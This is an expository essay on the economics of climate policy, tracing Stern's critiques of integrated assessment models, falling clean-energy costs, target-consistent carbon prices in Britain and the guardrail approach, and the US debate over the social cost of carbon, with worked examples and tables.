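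Comparing the two figures doesn't show whether the goal is worth its cost, because the world would suffer the damage from 2°C even if it met the goal. The benefit of meeting it is the extra damage avoided, from warming that in 2015 looked likely to reach about 4°C. The cost is also less alarming than it sounds. If consumption grew by 2 percent a year from 2015, it would be 5.4 times as high in 2100. Taking off 11.4 percent leaves it 4.8 times as high, so people would reach the business-as-usual level about six years late.

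### What the cost estimates leave out

Stern called all of these models IAMs, but most of the cost estimates come from larger, more detailed models of the energy system, a different family from DICE, FUND and PAGE. Users of these energy models set a limit on emissions or temperature and search for the cheapest way to stay within it. Most of the energy models contain no climate damage, so consumption under business as usual keeps growing however much coal people burn. Stern thought this baseline gave policymakers a "profoundly misleading message" that they could choose such a future.

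Suppose consumption would rise from 100 today to 540 in 2100 with no climate damage or climate policy, and that meeting the 2°C goal costs 5 percent of consumption. A modeller who leaves out climate damage will find that the policy lowers consumption in 2100 from 540 to 513. Now suppose unchecked warming would reduce consumption by 20 percent, and 2°C of warming would reduce it by 3 percent. Consumption in 2100 is then 432 without the policy and 498 with it.

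In this example, the policy leaves people better off only if unchecked warming would cost more than about 8 percent. With a loss of 5 percent, people would have 513 without the policy and 498 with it. How much Stern's objection to the baseline matters therefore depends on the damage function. It is a good objection to the way people read the IPCC's figures, but it doesn't show that modellers overestimated the cost of measures such as wind farms. An analyst who corrects the baseline and also counts the avoided damage as a benefit counts that damage twice.

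His other two objections do concern the cost of action. Stern said the models generally omit the costs of air pollution from burning fossil fuels, which he thought could be huge. When a clean power station replaces a coal plant, people nearby get cleaner air almost at once, so this benefit hardly depends on the discount rate or on whether other countries cut their emissions. However, Stern gave no figure for it. A sceptic could also reply that filters would remove much of the pollution more cheaply, and that climate policy should get credit only for the rest.

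Stern also thought modellers had failed to capture how using a new technology makes it cheaper. Engineers learn to install and repair it, factories grow, and lower prices attract more buyers. The knowledge can also spread to other products, for example when a battery developed for electric cars is used in a wheelchair. Stern cited research suggesting that these spillovers are larger for low-carbon technologies than for high-carbon ones.

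Economists often describe this feedback with Wright's law:

c = c₀(x/x₀)^(−b)

Here c is the cost of a unit once producers have made x units in total, c₀ was the cost when they had made x₀, and b sets how quickly they learn. Each doubling of total production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, and ten doublings cut it by 89 percent.

The alternative is to assume that the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, whatever anyone does. A government that believes this has a reason to wait, because solar panels will be cheaper in ten years anyway. Under Wright's law, waiting delays the fall in cost. With the same b, costs fall by about 11 percent a year if total production grows by 44 percent a year, but by only 3 percent if it grows by 10 percent. In 2013, Stern had similarly objected to models in which economic growth continues whatever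 happens to the climate.

### The call for a new generation of models

Stern wrote that small improvements to the existing models might not be enough, and he asked economists for new kinds of models.

One kind was the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model. Modellers use it to work out how households and firms would plan ahead in an economy where all the markets balance but random shocks, including climate shocks, keep occurring. The other kind was the agent-based model, in which a computer simulates many separate households, firms or banks that follow set rules, and the modeller watches what happens to the economy as a whole. Stern said that people in finance used agent-based models widely but nobody had yet seriously applied them to climate change.

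Agent-based models might address the complaint that DICE always settles into an orderly equilibrium, because their simulated economies can break down. But modellers would still have to decide how badly 4°C of warming hurts a farm or a bank, and they have no more evidence for that than for the damage function in DICE. Stern also wanted economists to state the uncertainty in the social cost of carbon whenever they published an estimate. So in 2016 he still believed that better models could help governments weigh the cost of action against the cost of inaction.

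### Solar, wind and battery prices since 2010

Nobody can yet observe the damage from 4°C of warming, but we can check modellers' past forecasts of clean energy costs. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of the cost of building solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year and the largest was under 6 percent, but the actual cost fell by 15 percent a year. A system that cost 100 in 2010 cost about 20 in 2020, compared with about 77 in the average projection and at least 54 in the most optimistic one.

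Modellers call these figures projections because they do not mean them as forecasts. The error still matters, because the IPCC's estimates of the cost of action come from models of this type.

Stern was slightly wrong about its source. According to Way and colleagues, many of these models do include Wright's law, but modellers add limits on how fast a technology can spread and a floor below which its cost cannot fall. Without some limits, a model may show solar farms going up faster than anyone could build them. But actual solar costs have repeatedly dropped below the floors.

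Way and colleagues then estimated the cost of the whole energy system to 2070 without such floors. They first tested their method by making about 6,000 forecasts for about 50 technologies, using only the data available at various past dates. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. They then compared a fast transition, which eliminates fossil fuels by around 2050, with a future in which fossil fuels continue to dominate. Both scenarios supply the same energy services, and demand grows by 2 percent a year.

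The fast transition's expected saving was about $12 trillion in present value at the Stern Review's discount rate of 1.4 percent, and about $5 trillion at 5 percent. It had roughly an 80 percent chance of being cheaper, whatever the discount rate. These figures exclude the benefits of avoided climate damage and cleaner air. If they are right, the fast transition would probably pay for itself at either side's rate, so the long argument over discounting matters much less than it did in 2006. The insurance premium that Dietz and Stern described in 2008 would then probably be negative.

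Part of the $12 trillion saving would probably come without any new policy, because the fossil-fuel future used as the baseline assumes that clean energy grows only very slowly, which is unlikely now that it is so cheap. This baseline is therefore misleading too, though in a different way from the one Stern criticized. Way and colleagues also chose the speed of each transition themselves, so they did not test whether the world could build that fast. They acknowledge that production does not directly cause costs to fall. Forecasts from Wright's law and from a fixed yearly decline have been about equally accurate, so it is hard to know how much of the fall in solar prices came from building more panels.

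Prices have kept falling since. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), gives the average cost of electricity from new plants over their lifetimes. For batteries, it gives the cost of installing a large four-hour battery.

| Technology | Cost in 2025 | Fall since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | $44 per MWh | 89% |
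| Onshore wind | $33 per MWh | 71% |
| Offshore wind | $78 per MWh | 63% |
| Grid batteries | about $140 per kWh | about 95% |

The price of battery packs, most of which go into vehicles, has fallen about as steeply. McKerracher, of the research firm BloombergNEF, puts the average at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down from $1,474 in 2010.

In 2016 Stern wrote that solar and onshore wind competed with coal and gas in several locations. By 2025, according to Dardour and colleagues, more than 90 percent of new large renewable projects produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market. Batteries are also making it less of a problem that solar panels produce nothing at night. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) reports a cost of $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour for round-the-clock solar power with storage in very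 sunny places. New coal power in China costs $70 to $85. But new gas plants in the United States can produce power for about $53, so fossil fuels are still cheaper in some markets.

Costs may not keep falling at this pace. Solar power cost the same in 2025 as in 2024, because higher financing costs cancelled out cheaper equipment. Outside China the average was $55 per megawatt-hour for solar and $51 for onshore wind. Dardour and colleagues attribute much of the recent drop in solar panel prices to Chinese manufacturers that built too much capacity and sold at thin margins, which is different from learning to make panels more cheaply.

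Stern was right by a wide margin about solar, wind and batteries, but Way and colleagues found that carbon capture had not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use and that nuclear power had become more expensive. A country that can replace its power stations and cars cheaply may still face high costs for cutting emissions from cement, aviation and farming. The price record shows that modellers were much too pessimistic about some important inputs, but we can't use it to work out what the IPCC's range of 2.9 to 11.4 percent should have been.

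### The Institute for Energy Research's reply

The Institute for Energy Research, an American free-market group, responded soon after Stern's article appeared. It took the article as an admission that the standard economic models do not support aggressive climate policy, and suggested that this was why Stern now called them misleading. It asked why he had not stressed their faults a decade earlier.

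This was a fair description of many models at the time. Nordhaus's optimum allowed much more warming than Stern's targets. But a model's failure to support a policy counts against the policy only if the model is reliable, and the Institute said that it did not endorse the models either. It could use them to show that politicians had been wrong to invoke an economic consensus, but not to argue for weaker action. Stern had been warning against relying on such models since 2008, so his criticism was not a sudden retreat. In 2015 he and Dietz had also shown that strong cuts are optimal even in DICE under other assumptions about growth and damage.

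The Institute was right on a narrower point, that models already counted some of the harms Stern implied they left out. He had written that damage estimates should include harm to well-being and loss of life "beyond simply reduced economic output". FUND puts a money value on deaths from heat, cold, malaria and diarrhoea, and on lost species. PAGE includes risks to ecosystems, and Stern's own Review had used it to estimate non-market damage. Tol and Hope, who built those two models, both commented under the article that Stern should have known better.

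That correction does not make the estimates reliable. FUND assumes that a person with the average income of a rich country in 1990 would pay at most $50 a year to prevent climate change from wiping out species. The Institute's long list of what FUND covers does not include mass migration or war, the effects that worried Stern most. The Institute also replied only to what he said about damage, and did not discuss the cost of cutting emissions.

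### Reading a price from a target

Governments that distrust the damage estimates still need a carbon price for everyday decisions, such as whether to build a road or insulate a hospital. They can derive one from the target they have already adopted. Stern had done this for the world in his Ely Lecture, where he chose a limit of 550 ppm and set the price at the cost of the most expensive emissions cut needed to meet it.

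Imagine a country that emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Its officials list the ways to cut emissions, starting with the cheapest.

| Measure | Cost per tonne | Possible cut (million tonnes) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulating buildings | £10 | 15 | 15 |
| Wind and solar power | £30 | 25 | 40 |
| Electric vehicles | £60 | 20 | 60 |
| Heat pumps | £110 | 15 | 75 |
| Cleaner steel and cement | £180 | 10 | 85 |

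A graph of this list is called a marginal abatement cost curve. Suppose the country has to cut 55 million tonnes. It needs all of the first two measures and three-quarters of the third, so the target-consistent carbon price is £60 a tonne. The whole programme costs £1.8 billion a year, so the average cost is much lower, at about £33 a tonne.

Officials can now use £60 a tonne to judge any other project. A scheme that avoids emissions at £45 a tonne is worth doing because it replaces some of the cuts that would have cost £60, but one that costs £80 is not, because the country can meet its target with cheaper cuts. If a new road adds 1,000 tonnes a year, its appraisal should include a cost of £60,000 a year, which is what someone else will have to spend to cut emissions by the same amount.

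Suppose the officials instead set the price at an estimate of damage. If the estimate were £25, they would only insulate buildings and would miss the target by 40 million tonnes. If it were £150, they would cut 75 million tonnes and overshoot. The consultant Paul Watkiss warned of this in his review of the British government's plans, *Peer Review of the Proposed Revised Approach to Carbon Valuation* (2009). He pointed out that Britain had not derived its targets from the social cost of carbon, so using that figure carried a high risk of missing or exceeding them.

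Cheaper technology lowers the carbon price only if the target stays the same. If the cost of electric vehicles fell to £25 a tonne, the first three measures would cover 60 million tonnes at £30 or less, and the price for a cut of 55 million tonnes would halve to £30. But if the government responded by raising the target to 80 million tonnes, the country would need cleaner steel and cement, and the price would be £180.

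### Britain's carbon values

Britain used the Stern Review's estimate of damage at first but later abandoned it. Price, Thornton and Nelson (2007), economists at the environment department, recommended a carbon value based on the social cost of carbon at the greenhouse gas concentrations the Review proposed. The government set the value at £25.50 per tonne of CO2e for 2007, rising by 2 percent a year.

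Eighteen months later the new Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) replaced it. DECC's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) gives two reasons: estimates of the social cost of carbon were very uncertain, and Britain now had legally binding limits on its emissions, known as carbon budgets. DECC agreed that in theory the two methods should give the same answer, as they do in Nordhaus's optimum. But in practice the government knew too little about the cost of cuts, and even less about the damage, to find that optimum.

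DECC set two carbon prices for 2020. Power stations and heavy industry were in the European Union's emissions trading scheme, which fixed the total number of permits. An extra tonne from a British power station left one fewer permit for others, so DECC priced it at the expected permit price, £25. Homes, farms and most transport were outside the scheme. Their price was £60 a tonne, which is what it would cost to cut their emissions enough to meet Britain's own target. From 2030 a single price would apply to all emissions.

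The table compares these values with later ones and with the 2007 formula carried forward. Each row uses prices from about its own time, so inflation accounts for a small part of the increase.

| Basis of the carbon value | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, set in 2007 | £33 | £40 | £60 |
| Target, set in 2009 | £25 or £60 | £70 | £200 |
| Target, set in 2021 | – | £280 | £378 |

In 2019 the government replaced its target of an 80 percent cut in emissions by 2050 with a target of net zero by the same year. Net zero means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as the country still emits. The UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) notes that renewable power and batteries had become cheaper faster than expected. Its carbon value for 2030 was still four times the one set in 2009, partly because net zero requires the most expensive measures on the cost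 curve.

The UK government took the new values largely from the IPCC's models. It started with the median 2040 carbon price, £326, from runs that limit warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century with at most a slight, temporary excess. It then assumed that the value grows by 1.5 percent a year, which gives £326 / 1.015^10, or about £280, for 2030. The models' median for 2030 was only £163, so the choice of growth rate alone raised the 2030 value by more than 70 percent. The government defended the flatter path by saying that Britain planned to cut emissions early.

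The uncertainty is also wider than the published range suggests. The government gave a margin of 50 percent either way, so a Scottish Government table lists values from £163 to £489 for 2040. But the government's own model had produced a price of £576 for that year.

So Britain replaced models of climate damage with models of the cost of cutting emissions, some of which are of the same type that had badly overestimated solar prices. This is still an improvement, because people can check a cost estimate within a few years against the prices of wind farms and heat pumps. The government has promised to review the values every five years. In December 2025, the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gave the value in use as £273 for that year, rising to £398 in 2050. These figures are the 2021 series adjusted for inflation.

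### The Stern–Stiglitz commission

In 2017 Stern applied the same approach to the Paris Agreement. He and the American economist Joseph Stiglitz led the High-Level Commission on Carbon Prices, which worked backward from the agreement's temperature goal instead of estimating damage. The commission concluded that meeting the goal would take a carbon price of at least $40 to $80 a tonne by 2020 and $50 to $100 by 2030, as long as governments supported it with other policies.

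These prices overlap with the $32 to $103 for 2015 that Dietz and Stern got by optimizing in their altered version of DICE. They are far below Britain's £280 (about $360 at the 2020 exchange rate) for 2030. Britain was aiming for 1.5°C, while the commission worked from the broader Paris goal. The commission was also recommending a price for emitters to pay, and it expected regulation and public investment to deliver some of the emissions cuts. British officials use their value to appraise projects rather than to charge emitters.

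Even for a single temperature limit, the models produce a wide range of carbon prices, depending on their assumptions about population, growth and technology. The UK government concluded that no single path of carbon prices is the correct one for a given target.

### Choosing the target

With the invented cost curve above, a cut of 55 million tonnes implies a price of £60, and a cut of 70 million tonnes implies a price of £110. The stricter target raises the yearly cost from £1.8 billion to £3.2 billion. To decide whether that is worth paying, the government also needs some view of the harm that emitting the extra 15 million tonnes would do.

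Two of the economists who reviewed DECC's plan made this point. Helm (2009), in *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, thought the method was correct for finding the cheapest way to meet a target but said the social cost of carbon was still relevant to efficiency. Kirk Hamilton of the World Bank was more critical, arguing in *Comments on Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) that an appraisal without the social cost of carbon was closer to a financial analysis than an economic one. A department can use a target-consistent value to tell whether a project is a cheap way to cut emissions, but not whether society gains from the cut.

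Hamilton's objection matters less for a single hospital or road, where officials have no authority to change the national target and mainly need to be consistent with one another. It matters a great deal when a government sets the target, as DECC accepted in 2009. DECC said it would keep using formal modelling to set targets, including estimates of the social cost of carbon, and would supplement it with political judgment and the results of international negotiations.

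## The dispute since 2021 over risk management and optimization

DECC stopped using damage estimates to price carbon in 2009, but it kept them as one guide to how strict the target should be. By 2021 Stern thought governments should not rely on them for that either. In *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change* (2021; published in the Journal of Economic Methodology in 2022), Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor argued that economists cannot use an optimizing model to choose a climate target, however much they improve it.

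This went further than Stern's earlier criticism. In 2013 he had suggested repairs to the growth equation, and in 2016 he had asked for new kinds of models. By 2021 economists had made many of the repairs, and several of the improved models supported limits close to those in the Paris Agreement. Stern and colleagues found these results more plausible, but they distrusted a method in which a few assumptions could change the recommended warming from 2°C to 4°C. They cited a survey in which estimates of the social cost of carbon ranged from about −$13 to $2,387 a tonne.

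A wide spread in results is a weak objection by itself, because economists can discard the worst of those studies. The paper's stronger argument is that some problems would remain even if the damage function were right.

### Problems that better data would not solve

To calculate expected utility, a modeller needs a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. Stern and colleagues thought nobody could supply these for warming of 3.5°C. They called this deep uncertainty, meaning that people know they don't know all the possible outcomes or their odds.

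Economists usually answer with a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had a probability for everything. On this view, a modeller can use experts' personal probabilities where there are no data. Stern and colleagues replied that those conditions are unconvincing for events unlike anything people have experienced, and that Savage himself thought his theory better suited to "small world" decisions.

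Other theories of choice don't rely on a single set of probabilities. In a theory Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, a person considers several sets of probabilities, calculates a policy's expected utility under each, and judges the policy by the lowest result. Someone who chooses this way will be more cautious than someone who averages the results, but is still optimizing. Deep uncertainty is therefore a better argument against maximizing expected utility than against calculation in general.

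Weitzman's dismal theorem points to a different problem. If expected utility is minus infinity on many emissions paths, a modeller cannot rank them, even when one is plainly safer than another. Nordhaus had answered that this does not happen if the risk grows slowly enough and the discount rate is high enough. Weitzman thought no plausible discount rate would remove the problem.

Stern and colleagues also objected to discounting climate damage at the average return on capital, about 7 percent, as some economists do, because that return includes a reward for bearing risk. If the owner of a nuclear power station discounted the future cost of cleaning up the site in the same way, greater uncertainty about the cost would raise the discount rate, and the owner would see less reason to set money aside. Like Weitzman, Stern and colleagues saw emissions cuts as insurance, and concluded that the right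 rate is probably below the return on safe investments, which was then under 1 percent after inflation.

Finally, optimizing models assume that people's tastes never change. If people come to prefer eating less meat, emissions fall without making anyone worse off, but a model based on their old tastes counts the change as a sacrifice. The criticism is fair, but it could excuse almost any policy, since the policy's supporters can always say that people will learn to like it.

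### The guardrail rule

Stern and colleagues called their alternative the guardrail approach. They described it partly as a proposal and partly as an account of how governments reached the Paris Agreement. It has roughly five steps.

1. Identify outcomes so bad that people would accept a substantial cost to avoid them, such as hundreds of millions of people having to leave their homes.
2. Find something measurable that drives the risk, such as temperature, and look for the level above which the danger becomes unacceptable.
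3. Check that staying below that level is feasible at a moderate cost. If it is, adopt the level as a limit.
4. Rule out every path that crosses the limit, then choose among the rest by cost, fairness and other ordinary criteria.
5. Revise the limit as evidence about the risks and costs improves.

The fourth step is the easiest to write down. If W(x) is welfare on path x, T(x) is the highest temperature the path reaches and T* is the limit, the task is to

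maximize W(x) subject to T(x) ≤ T*

A modeller can easily add this constraint to DICE. The model will then calculate the best way to stay within the limit, but it cannot determine what the limit should be.

Stern gave an example of the second step in his address to the Royal Economic Society that April. *A time for action on climate change and a time for change* (Stern, 2021) reports that 14 percent of the world's people would face severe heat at least once every five years with warming of 1.5°C, compared with 37 percent at 2°C. Evidence of this kind, which the IPCC collected in a 2018 report, persuaded many governments to aim for 1.5°C instead of 2°C. Stern said an economist could "rig up" an expected utility model to support the same limit, but the model would add little to the argument.

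Stern and colleagues compared the limit to the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers. The danger rises with every drink, and a driver just under the limit is hardly safer than one just over it. But a fixed number is easy to understand and enforce, and legislators can agree on it without putting a price on a road death. Similarly, more than 190 countries accepted the Paris goals without first agreeing on a discount rate or a damage function.

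That agreement is weaker evidence for the rule than they suggest, because the countries accepted a common goal without binding themselves to the cuts it requires. UNEP now projects 2.8°C of warming under current policies. If every affordable path crosses the limit, the fourth step rules them all out and gives no reason to prefer 1.8°C to 2.5°C. A government would have to return to the third step and ask how much extra cost it should accept to avoid each tenth of a degree.

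The third step is a rough comparison of costs and benefits. Stern and colleagues described the rule as lexicographic, meaning that avoiding catastrophe comes first and other aims matter only when choosing among the paths that avoid it. But they also wanted governments to consider the cost when setting the limit. In 2008 Dietz called the Stern Review's method "non-formalised cost-benefit analysis", and the label still fits this part of the rule.

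### A policy that costs 2 percent

Suppose a policy would cost 2 percent of consumption and remove a chance p of losing half of consumption. If baseline consumption is 1, people consume 0.98 with the policy. Without it, they consume 0.5 with probability p and 1 otherwise.

A risk-neutral person compares the averages. The average without the policy is 1 − 0.5p, so the policy is worth its cost if 0.5p is more than 0.02, which means p is more than 4 percent.

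If the elasticity of marginal utility, η, is 2, the utility of consumption c is −1/c. With the policy, utility is −1/0.98, or −1.0204. Without it, expected utility is −(1 − p) − 2p, which simplifies to −(1 + p). The policy is therefore worth its cost if p is more than about 2 percent.

The table gives this threshold for other values of η, and for a catastrophe that destroys 90 percent of consumption.

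| η | Threshold for p, loss of half | Threshold for p, loss of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral about risk) | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.04% |

Suppose experts' estimates of p range from 1 to 20 percent. With η = 2, people should pay at most p/(1 + p) of their consumption to remove a chance p of losing half of it. That is about 1 percent of consumption at the lowest estimate and nearly 17 percent at the highest. The policy costs twice what it is worth at the lowest estimate and about an eighth of what it is worth at the highest, so the model alone cannot determine whether the policy is worth adopting.

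A defender of optimization can reply that we should average the experts' estimates. If we give the 20 percent estimate just 6 percent of the weight and the 1 percent estimate the rest, the average is 2.1 percent, which is enough to justify the policy. This is a good answer when the policy is cheap. But if the policy cost 10 percent of consumption, the average would have to exceed 11 percent, so the 20 percent estimate would need more than half the weight. The decision would then depend on how much we trust each expert, which is the kind of judgment Stern and colleagues thought nobody could make reliably.

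A government could instead adopt a rule that the chance of such a loss must stay below 1 percent. Every expert puts the chance at 1 percent or more without the policy, so they can all agree that the government has to act. The government then only needs to find the cheapest way to comply, and nobody has to agree on p or η.

But the value judgment now lies in choosing the 1 percent limit. If the optimist is right, people give up 2 percent of consumption to avoid an average loss of 0.5 percent, which makes sense in the model only if η is at least about 3.7. A limit of 5 percent would be less cautious, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one limit to the other.

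The disagreement about p also returns if a policy reduces the danger without removing it. Suppose a cheaper policy cuts the chance of catastrophe by nine-tenths. The optimist thinks this leaves 0.1 percent, well within the limit, while the pessimist thinks it leaves 2 percent. Governments can avoid arguing about this every year by setting the limit in degrees or tonnes, which they can measure. But they still have to decide how many degrees are safe enough, and the experts who disagree about p will disagree about that too.

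### Policies beyond a carbon price

After choosing a limit, a government has to decide how to stay within it. In the standard models, the only market failure is that nobody pays for the harm their emissions do, so a carbon price is the only policy needed. Stern and colleagues listed six market failures that affect the climate and proposed policies for each.

| Market failure | Proposed policies |
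|---|---|
| People do not pay for the harm from their emissions | Carbon tax, tradable permits, regulation |
| Inventors receive only part of the benefit of their inventions | Tax incentives, publicly funded research |
| Households and small firms cannot borrow for worthwhile investments | Green development banks, loan guarantees |
| Power grids and transport systems need coordination | Public investment, city planning |
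| Buyers and investors do not know how much carbon is involved | Labels, disclosure rules |
| Markets ignore benefits such as cleaner air | Regulation that takes account of health and nature |

A carbon price may achieve little for a family that cannot get a loan to insulate its house, or for a wind farm with no connection to the grid. Economists have known since the 1950s that correcting one market failure can have unexpected effects when others remain, which they call the theory of the second best. Stern and colleagues concluded that several policies together could meet a climate target at a lower cost than the standard models suggest.

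They admitted that market failures can in theory also cause too much investment in clean technology, but thought these failures lead to too little. Governments can fail too, as when a subsidy or building standard costs far more per tonne than officials expected. A ministry with dozens of climate policies needs some way to notice such overruns. This is one of the best arguments for a common carbon value, and a target-consistent carbon price can serve this purpose as well as a damage estimate.

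### The defence of the social cost of carbon

In August 2021, four American economists replied in the journal Science to the first version of the paper. They argued that the US government should improve its estimate of the social cost of carbon and keep using it (Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues, 2021). One of them, James Stock, had already written a longer defence with Gilbert Metcalf.

Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, started from what regulators need. An official writing a fuel economy rule has to compare the extra cost of each car with the petrol saved, the cleaner air and the avoided emissions. If the official has no value for the avoided emissions, they count as zero in that comparison.

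This happened in 2006, when the US road safety agency set fuel economy standards for light trucks. The agency gave avoided emissions no value because, it said, published estimates of the damage varied too much. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that this was arbitrary, because the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero." The agency then proposed $7 a tonne, the average of $14 for damage to the whole world and zero for damage to the United States. By October it had switched to $2 for domestic damage and $33 for global damage. That year the Environmental Protection Agency was using $40 and $68 for global damage, based on much of the same research. In 2009 the government set up the working group that produced the $21 estimate, so that agencies would share one official figure.

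That figure can decide whether a regulation passes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of an EPA rule on car emissions that was expected to cost $350 billion. Without counting carbon, the rule had benefits of $280 billion, which left a net loss of $70 billion. When the EPA included the value of the avoided emissions, the rule showed a net gain of $100 billion.

A target-consistent price would also give officials a number, but Aldy and colleagues objected, much as Hamilton had in 2009, that it contains no information about benefits. If a government tightens its target for no good reason, every project that cuts emissions looks more valuable, although a tonne of carbon dioxide does no more harm than before. Any target involves a trade-off, and a damage estimate at least lets readers see and dispute its assumptions.

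Aldy and colleagues also doubted that target-consistent prices are easier to estimate. In models the IPCC reviewed, the carbon price needed to limit warming to 1.5°C ranged from $135 to $5,500 a tonne. Much of this spread comes from guesses about technologies that barely exist, such as burning plants for power and burying the carbon dioxide. Optimistic assumptions can be hidden in this method, as they can in a damage function. British officials, for example, lowered one of their price paths by assuming that the country would buy emissions cuts abroad after 2030.

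They also argued that an estimate of global damage supports cooperation because it leads each country to count the harm its emissions do to others, which a national target does not measure. If every country used the estimate, the world would cut emissions where doing so is cheapest.

In *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2017) defended the models more generally, arguing that researchers increasingly need to link the steps from emissions to damage as they learn more about each one. A government that chooses a target by judgment still has to make those links, but nobody can check them. In his 2018 Nobel lecture, he also warned that limiting warming to 1.5°C was "essentially infeasible" in DICE, but in 2021 Stern called the goal achievable if governments moved quickly. Nordhaus's doubts look better founded today, though this may be due more to weak policy than to the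 costs in his model.

The optimal warming in DICE has also fallen. Stern and colleagues criticized results in which it exceeded 3°C by 2100, which they described as 3.5 to 4°C. In the 2023 version the optimum is 2.6°C, and limiting warming to 2°C would cost little more. The two sides now disagree more about method than about temperature.

### Stern's replies

In January 2022, Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues answered some of these objections in *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal*. Since 1981, American presidents have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, and Aldy and colleagues thought a price based only on costs would fail that test. Stern and colleagues replied that the government had already weighed costs against benefits, "explicitly or implicitly," when it chose its target. If the target is right, the price consistent with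 it should be close to the social cost of carbon, so it would be a fair estimate of the damage.

This reply works only if the government chose its target well, which was the point in dispute. A comparison that officials made implicitly is also hard to check. In case the courts rejected the argument, Stern and colleagues suggested adding the target to an integrated assessment model as a constraint, or at least checking the official estimate against the price consistent with the target.

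They had a better answer on uncertainty. A damage estimate has to cover the whole world for centuries, while a target-consistent price for the next decade depends mostly on technologies that already exist. They cited work by Noah Kaufman and others that put the 2030 price needed to reach net zero in 2050 at $77 to $124 a tonne, a much narrower range than $135 to $5,500. The range is narrower partly because Kaufman's team looked only at the near term. Such calculations also have to assume what other policies the government will adopt.

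Each side compared the best version of its own method with the worst version of the other's. Aldy and colleagues found that target-consistent prices varied more than the government's damage estimates, but the government had used only three models and a few fixed discount rates. Damage estimates also vary enormously across all published studies.

Some economists close to Stern preferred to repair the official estimate of the social cost of carbon. In *Eight priorities for calculating the social cost of carbon*, Wagner, Anthoff and colleagues (2021) wanted it to include the latest science and to state every assumption openly, including the ethical ones. The group included Stock and Stern's co-author Dietz. Stating the ethical assumptions would partly answer Stern's complaint that modellers hide value judgments inside a single number, but not his concerns about deep uncertainty.

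### Pindyck's survey of experts

Pindyck had already tried a method between the two, based on the simpler calculation he had proposed in 2013. For *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018), he asked several hundred economists and climate scientists how likely climate change was to reduce GDP by various amounts within 50 years, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent a loss of 20 percent or more. He did not ask what would cause the losses.

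From each expert's answers he calculated an average social cost of carbon:

average cost per tonne = B/E

B is the present value of the losses avoided by preventing the extreme outcomes, and E is the total cut in emissions needed to prevent them. If avoiding the extremes is worth $100 trillion and requires cutting emissions by a trillion tonnes, the average benefit is $100 a tonne. A higher discount rate matters less here than in the usual calculation because Pindyck discounted future emissions cuts as well as future benefits.

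He illustrated the method with an imaginary expert who gives a 75 percent chance that climate change will cost either nothing or 2 percent of GDP. The expert also gives a 5 percent chance of losing 20 percent of GDP and a 4 percent chance of losing 50 percent. Those two larger losses have a combined probability of 9 percent but account for about 60 percent of the expected loss.

The real answers implied an average cost of $200 a tonne or more. Climate scientists' answers implied about $300 and economists' about $170. When Pindyck dropped the outliers and kept only experts who were confident in their answers, the figure fell to between $80 and $100, about twice the official American estimate at the time. Many respondents thought there was at least a 20 percent chance of losing a fifth of GDP or more.

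Pindyck said the answers varied too much to support a single estimate, so a survey like his would not settle the worked example either. Howard and Sylvan (2016) proposed using such surveys to set the inputs of the existing models instead of replacing them. Metcalf and Stock preferred the models. In *The role of integrated assessment models in climate policy* (2015), an earlier summary of their work, they judged expert opinion and four other alternatives by five standards, including use of the best science and protection from political influence, and concluded that each alternative failed several of the standards.

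Pindyck also offered a more favourable view of targets in his 2016 lecture slides, *Taxes, Targets, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, where he described the 2°C goal as the result of a bargain between polluters and the people they harm. If both sides bargain well, a target can reflect costs and benefits without anyone calculating them. But most of the people whom climate change will harm have not been born, and no one at the talks is bound to represent them.

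### American carbon values from 2010 to 2025

The official American estimate has changed several times since the working group published its first figures. The table gives the central values.

| Published | For emissions in | Value per tonne | In dollars of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2020 | $26 | 2007 |
| 2016 | 2020 | $42 | 2007 |
| First Trump administration | 2030 | $8 | 2018 |
| 2021 (interim) | 2020 | $51 | 2020 |
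| 2023 (EPA) | 2020 | $190 | 2020 |

Some of these changes came from research and others from politics. The working group raised its estimate between 2010 and 2016 because the modellers had updated DICE, FUND and PAGE, partly to include sea level rise. According to *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide* in Issues in Science and Technology, President Trump disbanded the group in March 2017, shortly after the National Academies had recommended improvements to its methods. His administration then reached the $8 figure by leaving out damage to other countries.

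President Biden brought the group back on his first day in office and asked for an interim value within 30 days. The group chose $51, which was the Obama administration's estimate adjusted for inflation, with a range from $14 to $152. Stern and colleagues objected that $51 was too low to be consistent with Biden's goal of net-zero emissions by 2050. In 2023 the EPA raised the figure to $190, almost four times as high. It used newer estimates of damage and lowered the central discount rate from 3 to 2 percent. The lower rate alone makes a loss a century away count for more than twice as much.

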